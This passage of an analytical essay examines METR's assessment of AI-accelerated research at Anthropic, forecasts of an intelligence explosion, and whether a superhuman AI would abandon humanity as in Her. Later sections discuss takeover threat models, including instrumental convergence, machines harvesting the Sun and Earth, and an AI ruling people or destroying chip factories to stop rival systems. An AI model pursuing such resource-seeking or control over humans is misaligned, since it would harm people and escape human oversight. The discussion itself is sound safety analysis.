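METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR accepts that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even with the full data, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence.

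Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable if the methods work, but without such an account, nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim that AI causes most of the acceleration.

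The evaluators also faced some pressure. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

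Still, the published index alone is evidence of some acceleration, and METR had little reason to exaggerate. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement.) Evidence that changes the minds of the people who examine it deserves some weight even if others cannot see it, though less than evidence everyone can check.

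### A faster pace or a pace that keeps rising

A company's pace can rise once and then hold steady, or it can keep rising because each improvement speeds up the next. Only the second would be an intelligence explosion. The table shows how much progress four hypothetical companies make, measured in years at the old pace.

| Company | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
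| Keeps the old pace | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Doubles its pace for one year, then falls back | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Doubles its pace once and keeps it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Doubles its pace every year | 2 | 6 | 14 |

The last three companies look the same after one year, roughly the time METR's data cover. METR can't distinguish them using a single ratio of 1.9 between two periods. It would need to know whether the pace rose within the second period, and its published results contain only hints of this.

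AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed or fail. New methods like these can speed up progress without making the next method easier to find.

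METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of it now. If the overall pace stayed near twice the old one throughout, AI's contribution must have grown as that of the other factors shrank. AI would then be speeding up its own development, but the pace would not yet be compounding. If the pace has risen in recent months, as some of METR's indicators suggest, compounding is more likely.

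A lasting doubling could also come from a loop too weak to sustain itself. In a rough calculation by Cunningham and his fellow economists, the loop could more than double the pace of software progress and still fade without new people and chips. The danger is that better models may strengthen such a loop until it can sustain itself.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, and no strongly diminishing returns. It concluded that there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this finding.

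### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, reaches a much more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers about tenfold. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

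Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each contributed half of past progress, and total progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, better methods must contribute three times as much as they did. If methods had contributed two thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times. She uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

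Researchers also need compute to test their methods. Cotra assumes that their labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, so without extra compute, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in discovery. Her range of a two- to threefold speed-up would therefore take four to nine times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses faster uses up its easier ideas sooner, and its human staff does not grow fast enough to make up for this, so AI's help must keep increasing just to maintain the higher pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI must be multiplying labour by about ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

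The tenfold figure is much less certain than METR's doubling, because the starting figure has a wide range and squaring magnifies any error. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right and methods supplied half of past progress, discovery of new methods would have to be 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives a required labour gain of about 3.2 times, compared with 9 times if total progress had doubled. The required gain would be lower still if something other than AI caused part of the speed-up.

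The result also depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour alone could not triple the rate of discovery. So if Cotra is right that AI tripled the rate, either the shortage of chips limits research less than this assumes, or AI has also made experiments more efficient. Either would make an intelligence explosion easier.

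She finds support in reports from Anthropic's staff that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. But the figures come largely from informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

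People who had looked closely at earlier claims gave much lower figures. When Anthropic's employees estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that AI was speeding up their labour by only about 1.55 times. That would speed up discovery by about a quarter under Cotra's square rule. The guess concerned an older model, so both figures could be right, but only if AI had improved enormously within months.

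The results of such surveys also depend heavily on wording. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI tools made them a median of three times faster, but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For instance, a programmer may finish three times as many tasks because AI makes minor ones worth attempting. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's staff survey was too small and crude to provide much evidence about the level of risk.

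Even a true tenfold gain would lead to superintelligence within a year only if AI's help kept growing faster than the remaining ideas got harder. Cotra calls her extrapolation naive, and it is best read as a calculation of what would happen if the recent acceleration compounded. METR's finding makes that possibility more serious, but one year of data cannot confirm it.

### A prospectus and a disputed threshold

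Anthropic itself comes close to METR's conclusion. According to Cotra, the company said in the prospectus for its planned stock-market flotation that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The second part requires only plausibility, which METR's estimate more than satisfies. The first part is less clear, because METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the required level and its range extends well below. METR also compares recent progress with an average from March 2024 onwards, which may not be the fastest rate Anthropic ever sustained. However, the word "expect" makes the threshold easier to meet, because a company that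 sees its pace rising can meet it before the measured rate is high enough.

A company about to sell shares might want investors to believe that its research is accelerating, but two months earlier Anthropic had given the public the impression of a smaller speedup than its data supported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

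METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

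McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions, including that progress could accelerate further by default, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis and say where it stood in relation to its policy. An analysis that included the redacted evidence would be far more useful than another overall estimate, but his reasons for the redactions make such an analysis unlikely.

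### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", a guest post published on Noahpinion two months before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that an explosion was not imminent. Noahpinion lists his four main points, and METR's findings relate to each of them.

| Naam's point in September | METR's finding at Anthropic in November |
|---|---|
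| AI automates only short pieces of research | AI helps mainly as an assistant, with signs of more independent work to come |
| Diminishing returns limit what each gain in AI adds | No strong diminishing returns seen, but with low confidence |
| Faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money | Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration |
| Progress shows no sign of acceleration | Scores on Anthropic's index rise 1.9 times as fast as before |

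The report is consistent with his first point but weakens his conclusion. AI that can't complete a long project may still speed up the people running the project, as a good laboratory technician does. Its limitation to short tasks is a better argument against full automation than against a large speed-up.

METR only partly answers Naam's argument about compute and money. Training compute was still growing, even if no faster than before, and Anthropic also needs compute for experiments and for the AI agents that assist its staff. If spending on those rose sharply, the acceleration could still have been expensive. METR had data on the cost of the agents, but readers can't work out how much the extra progress cost from a finding about training compute alone.

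His last point is now the weakest, at least for Anthropic, though it still describes the public record fairly well. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That record doesn't include Anthropic's unreleased models, so outsiders could not have seen the recent part of METR's trend. The best score can also keep rising at a steady rate while one company catches up with its rivals.

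Before these newer models appeared, the same numbers could support either side. Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, noted that Mythos seemed to follow the trend on one chart, but on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in just over two months. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that Naam had only converted the scores to the public scale. The disagreement was partly about which earlier models to compare Mythos with.

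In a follow-up, Naam argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. If he is right, the 20 million AI researchers that OpenAI might run would achieve much less than people might expect from so many. METR's report does not settle whether he is right, because it mainly describes AI helping people.

### How much of the research AI does

In June, The Anthropic Institute reported that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. It added that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. If METR's estimate is right, the eightfold increase in code came with at most a few-fold increase in progress. Evidently, either writing code was not the main thing holding research back, or much of the new code mattered less than what came before.

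A more relevant figure is the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic says this rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August 2026, although it used its own models to make the ratings. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from this rise that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation by the end of that year.

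Companies will probably automate the easiest work first, so even if the automated share rises steeply to 26 per cent, it may level off before it reaches 100. The remaining human work also limits the overall gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research therefore requires AI to help substantially with the other 74 per cent too.

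OpenAI's figures suggest it is at a similar stage. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Theo Jaffee, a commentator cited by Noahpinion, took OpenAI's data to mean that AI could not yet fully automate even the smaller research tasks.

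OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress". The goal implies that OpenAI does not think it has such a system now. An intern who needs help with half of their tasks can still save a laboratory a lot of time. But someone has to notice when each intern goes wrong, which limits how many the laboratory can use.

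### Has the singularity begun?

Some industry leaders say the singularity is already here, though whether they are right depends largely on what they mean by it. Sam Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In January 2026 Elon Musk posted on X that "we have entered the Singularity".

In Vinge's view, a singularity makes the future impossible to foresee. Altman's essay doesn't fit that view, whether or not its forecasts prove right, because it predicts that AI will make new discoveries in 2026 and robots will do real-world tasks in 2027. He also expected that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

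Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that design better machines without depending on people for the crucial steps. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet do this. Altman called AI's help with research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is a good description because people still do much of the work. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also treats the full version as still to come, since he gave odds on its arrival by the end of 2028.

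Kurzweil's singularity has not begun either, because people have not yet connected their brains to the cloud. The declarations that the singularity has begun are easiest to defend if the word is used in its loosest sense, to mean accelerating change, since AI now helps improve AI and progress has sped up in at least one company. But in that sense, the singularity could have begun with the first computers that helped engineers design their successors.

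### Superhuman AI without an explosion

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, doubts that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters as much as its participants think. He points out that nobody counted AI's leap in mathematics over the past three years as one. Even if progress only continues at its current rate, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and later in robotics and other physical work.

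Steady progress could be enough to reach superhuman AI without an intelligence explosion. Suppose superhuman AI is six years away at the old pace. A company that doubled its pace once and kept it there would need three years, and one whose pace doubled at the start of every year would need two, so the explosion would save only one year. If the goal were 30 years away at the old pace, however, the first company would need fifteen years and the second about four.

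Smith also thinks steady progress could feel sudden to the people it affects. A technology often makes little difference to an industry until it becomes good enough to be worth buying, and then firms adopt it quickly. He cites research showing this pattern for electrification and machines with built-in computers, and calls such shifts "little local Singularities". An accountant could see AI go from a minor convenience to a serious competitor in a year, even if its scores on every index had risen in a straight line.

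But steady progress on benchmarks doesn't guarantee that AI will become superhuman at everything. Smith's expectation is plausible, but it's based on a trend in tasks with checkable answers, and progress may be slower in work such as running a business.

The difference between steady and explosive progress also matters more for AI safety than he suggests. He partly accepts this, since he thinks slowing AI down might give safety researchers time to catch up if progress is steady, but not if it explodes. With steady progress, they could study each model, find what went wrong and use the lesson on the next, whereas in an explosion the next model might arrive before they had finished testing the last.

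## Would a superhuman AI leave?

However fast AI improves, it would also need a reason to leave humans, as it does at the end of *Her*. Several writers have suggested reasons, but most of these lead to a different ending from the one Theodore experiences.

### What counts as abandonment

Someone whose companion has just stopped answering might find it hard to tell abandonment from several other outcomes.

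| Outcome | What the AI does | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Goes elsewhere and ends contact | They carry on without it |
| Extinction | Kills people or takes what they need to live | They die, whether or not the AI then leaves |
| Rule | Controls people, in person or through agents | They live under its decisions |
| Indifference while staying | Ignores people and pursues its own aims on Earth | They compete with it for land and power |
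| Withdrawal of a product | Nothing; its owner switches it off | They lose it, and the owner usually offers another |

An AI could leave and still kill everyone, if it took the Earth apart for materials before flying away. One that merely stopped talking to people would still need electricity, so they would have to keep competing with it for power stations.

The closest real event is OpenAI's withdrawal of a product, GPT-4o, the model whose launch Sam Altman had marked with the word "her". OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second removal, which took effect on 13 February. Users mourned GPT-4o, but it was still running, and developers could reach it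 through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the model.

OpenAI, not GPT-4o, made the decision to withdraw the model, and it could do so because it controlled the model. An AI can abandon people only if nobody can stop it. The episode is useful evidence of how people react to losing an AI, but it isn't evidence that an AI would choose to leave.

### Human talk is too slow

Samantha's own reason for leaving is that she thinks much faster than Theodore. To a mind a million times as fast as his, a half-minute pause would feel like about a year, and a ten-minute phone call like about nineteen years.

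Only a mind that had to pay attention the whole time would find this unbearable. A program can save its place in a conversation, work on something else and resume when the next word arrives, as web servers do with thousands of slow visitors. It could also run a copy of itself at human speed, to which half a minute would seem as long as it does to a person.

Ray Kurzweil makes a related objection in his review of the film. If the operating systems are advancing as quickly as Jonze shows, a relationship with an ordinary human takes up less and less of their capacity. By the end, Kurzweil writes, Samantha could maintain her relationship with Theodore using "a trivial portion of her capacity". At the rate he expects, one doubling a year, a relationship that took all her capacity at first would take about a thousandth of it after ten years. She began as Theodore's assistant and therapist, and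 he still needs both. Kurzweil accepts that her exit makes a satisfying ending for Theodore, but he finds her explanation unconvincing.

His objection shows that Samantha doesn't have to leave, and it applies to her because she says she still loves Theodore. But it doesn't show that a superhuman mind would stay, since the small effort required matters only if the mind wants to keep talking to him. A mind that felt nothing for him might resent giving him even a thousandth of its capacity, but it could just stop replying. Human slowness might explain why an AI falls silent, but not why it would travel anywhere.

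Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* imagines a less peaceful outcome of the speed gap. Humans discover that they live in a simulation run by slower and less intelligent aliens. The aliens are so slow that the humans have millions of years of their own time to study the aliens' technology, find weaknesses in it and escape by building self-replicating machines in the aliens' world. As fiction, the story proves nothing about real AI, but it illustrates how a fast mind might find slow ones useful or dangerous as well as dull.

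### More energy and matter in space

A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) says people explore mainly for resources, freedom and curiosity, and thinks only resources would be imperative for a superintelligence. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, also bases his forecast on resources. In a 2017 speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said AIs would realise that most resources are in space, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expected them to travel by radio at the speed of light and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, expanding "in a way where humans cannot follow". Slower machines would first have to travel out and build the receivers. A year earlier, he had predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will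 Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*.

The physicist Frank Tipler (2015) writes in *AI's Will Save Us All* that AIs will "leave the Earth, and never look back". He expects no violence, because humans need only a thin shell of air around one small planet, and the machines will have the rest of the universe. He compares their departure to early humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back.

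Millions of people live in the Rift Valley today. Some early humans spread across the world while others stayed, and in the nineteenth century descendants of those who left returned to East Africa as colonial rulers. Tipler's own example shows that a population can expand without giving up the place where it began.

In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi expects people and machines to compete for land at first, then to be separated by something like a treeline, with the machines in space and most of the Earth left to people. But trees stop at the treeline because they can't grow beyond it. The vacuum of space would confine people to Earth in the same way, but it wouldn't stop machines from staying there too, since they run well on Earth.

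A machine seeking resources would also have good reason to start nearby. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun is eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Schmidhuber's asteroids are in the solar system too. Every factory that could build the first spacecraft is on Earth, so an AI would depend on this planet most in the years just before it could leave.

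Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a departure in more detail than either of them, and in his version humans send the superintelligence away. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, robot companies do all the work by about 2050, and people live on the taxes these companies pay. Voters ban dangerous growth on Earth. Anyone who wants to become a superhuman machine must give up their legal status as a human and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to set up a home in space. Companies move their research off Earth to avoid high taxes on large facilities but keep sending product designs back to their human customers.

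This arrangement ends when a company fails and nobody supervises its research division in space any more. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" in a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University. In a Wired interview, also archived by Elon University, he said that machines in space would outstrip those on Earth and eventually be tempted to use the planet themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said.

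In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec still thought that people could get "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, but he believed the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He was not much alarmed, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children. Citing him in support of abandonment overlooks the later part of his account, in which the machines come back.

### Turning inward

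The futurist John Smart thinks advanced minds go in the opposite direction from Schmidhuber's. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, recalls presenting this idea, the transcension hypothesis, at a Royal Society conference in 2010. His 2012 paper, *The transcension hypothesis*, proposes that a universal process of development leads every sufficiently advanced civilisation into "inner space". In Messerly's (2016) account, *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*, civilisations compute at ever smaller, denser and more efficient scales until they reach something like a black hole. They disappear from view, which would explain why astronomers have found no aliens even though some estimates suggest there should be many.

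Of all the theories, this one comes closest to Samantha's upgrade "past matter". Its main evidence is that we see no sign of other civilisations, but we would also see none if no other advanced civilisation had ever arisen. Smart also relies on a comparison with biology, where embryos of the same species develop in much the same way. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare. Biologists know how often embryos fail from observing a great many, but there is no comparable record for civilisations because nobody has watched even one reach maturity.

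Denser computing also does not imply that an AI would want less matter, since a mind that can do more with each gram has more reason to want another. Moravec too expected machines to shrink their workings, down to the subatomic scale, but he thought competition would at the same time drive the whole mass of them outwards towards the Earth.

Smart's hypothesis is about whole civilisations, so even if it is true, people might go with their machines, perhaps by merging with them as Kurzweil expects. In *Her*, the machines leave without people, and Smart's comparison with embryos gives no reason to expect that.

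### Leaving for our own good

A kinder explanation is that a superhuman AI would leave because its presence harmed people. There is some evidence that AI companions can do harm. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites research on users who felt anxiety and guilt, and who kept returning to a companion that distressed them. Small's *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (2026) reports that several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI mention GPT-4o. Greater intelligence could make the problem worse. Moravec expected superintelligent companies to understand their customers so well that, just by doing their jobs, they would steer them as adults redirect toddlers.

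An AI that worried about this could do something milder than leave the planet, such as talking to people less, no longer flattering them, or introducing lonely users to one another. If it left, developers would build another AI, which might care less about people. The more harm it thought AI could do, the more reason it would have to stay and guard against the next one. Leaving for people's sake would make sense only if the AI thought it was worse for them than its replacement would be.

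### Intelligence does not choose the goal

Each of these explanations assumes that a superhuman AI would want a particular thing, whether starlight, contemplation or human welfare. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence does not by itself produce any such desire. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could excel at all three and want only to calculate more digits of pi. He warns against assuming that a superintelligence would value contemplation or renounce material things.

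Bostrom argues that an AI clever enough to discover what is truly worth wanting might not be motivated by the discovery, but still plan superbly. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could be an excellent planner.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict that an AI would stay. To predict what an AI will want, Bostrom suggests looking first at what its designers intended. A company built Samantha to serve its customers, so if it succeeded, she should want to keep serving them. An AI copied from a human might instead inherit that person's motives. The film's Alan Watts is a reconstruction of a man who wrote about Zen, so he might well prefer contemplation to managing someone's email, but that preference would come from Watts and not from being superhuman.

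Bostrom's remaining method is to ask what would be useful for almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom calls his own version the instrumental convergence thesis. The machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi needs computers, and therefore matter and energy. Even a machine with the goal of making only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to recount them in case it had made a mistake. An AI whose goals concerned only its home planet would still have reason to gather materials from elsewhere, both to defend the planet and to plan how to use it.

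Bostrom expects such a mind to send self-copying probes in all directions, forming a growing sphere centred on its original planet. The machines would spread to other stars while also remaining on Earth, where people would be a physical resource for them and possibly a threat.

Not everyone accepts this forecast. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because telling which option gives an agent more power sometimes requires knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a mind far beyond human ability might have such a chance.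 Both papers make it less certain that a superhuman AI would seize the Earth, but neither gives a reason why it would leave.

### A little sunlight for the Earth

Some optimists argue that, whatever its motives, a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024, in an essay now published by MIRI as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines machines surrounding the Sun with a shell that collects its energy. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would lose them only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the loss wouldn't be enough reason to leave the gap, just as Bernard Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it, though $77 is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

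Yudkowsky argues that people could not rely on trade with a superintelligence to secure the sunlight they need. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour, yet specialising and trading saves it one hour of work in 26 and saves the neighbour five in 50. But he points out that the law assumes both parties continue to exist. Horses went to the glue factory once cars arrived, because a horse's work was not always worth its hay. Similarly, a superintelligence might get more out of the Earth's sunlight than out of anything people could make with it.

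A better reply is that the machines would need to care about us only slightly. If they devoted a billionth of their resources to keeping people alive, that would cover the Earth's sunlight twice over. A critic in the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepts the essay's conclusion only if the AIs do not care about us. Yudkowsky agrees that caring would make the difference, but says that the size of the Solar System then hardly matters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts could power everyone alive. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and an AI that cared could spare it even if the Earth's share were all there was.

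He also believes that developers do not know how to make a superintelligence care. This seems too confident if it includes caring slightly, since today's models learn from human writing and their developers train them to be considerate, and some of that might survive. But slight concern may not help us much. The AI would have to care about living people rather than a complete record of them, and that concern would compete with others. Arnault could give $77 to each of about 2.2 billion causes, but there are many more possible causes than that.

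An AI that spared people would give up some sunlight and also take a risk, because people left alone with their computers could build a rival superintelligence. An AI with a slight wish to keep people alive and a strong wish to avoid rivals could satisfy both by staying to watch them. So even if the argument from slight concern is right, it makes human survival more likely but not the AI's departure, and the survivors might live under permanent supervision.

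### Everyone would have to go

Yudkowsky's essay also considers an AI with small ambitions, which escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. The makers of an AI that left for a distant star would do the same, so people would not be without AI for long. They would also train the next model to be less inclined to leave, and after a few such losses they would have one that stays.

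The ending of *Her* requires all the systems to leave. If twenty developers each had a superhuman system, and each system independently had a 90 per cent chance of leaving, the chance that all twenty left would be only 12 per cent. The mass exit is more plausible in the film because its operating systems all seem to be OS ONE, and copies of a single model might all reach the same decision. Models from rival companies would be less likely to do so.

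A departing AI might try to stop people from building a replacement. It could persuade them not to, but it would have to persuade every later generation too. Or it could destroy the chip factories and come back to destroy them again whenever someone rebuilt them. In that case it would not have abandoned people, because it would still be ruling them on the question that mattered most to it.

Three days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users' efforts to build their own replacements. OpenAI had used users' earlier complaints to make its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, warmer and easier to customise. But GPT-5.1 also left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

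### What people would lose

More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, Small reports, and one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, found that users felt they had lost a unique individual. Some blamed particular people at OpenAI for the loss, and one wished for a chance to say goodbye.

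OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users, or 100,000 in every hundred million, still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that after first removing the model, OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. If the 0.1 per cent is a share of all users, including the many who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could.

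*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protests as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. The users may have had both reasons. OpenAI said they missed the model's warmth and needed time to move creative work to its successors.

The study of chatbot "deaths" draws on the idea of ambiguous loss, in which the lost person is neither fully present nor fully gone. GPT-4o fits this description because it was still running somewhere its users could not easily reach, and Samantha fits it too. She gives Theodore the goodbye that GPT-4o's users wanted, but she also tells him to come and find her, which could keep a lonelier man waiting for years. The same study reports that people turn to AI companions when their attachment needs are not met elsewhere. A departure would therefore be hardest on people who had nobody to sit with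 afterwards, as Theodore has Amy.

The practical losses could be much greater. Jonze's operating systems mostly handle letters and email, and the city still works the morning after they go. People in Moravec's 2050 rely on robots for food, medicine, income and protection from other robots. If those robots left, their owners would have to run farms and hospitals that no living person had ever run. Ordinary software and older, less capable AI would help if anyone had kept them working. A society that thought its AI might leave could pay some people to keep practising the old skills, but this would look more like a waste of money the longer the AI stayed.
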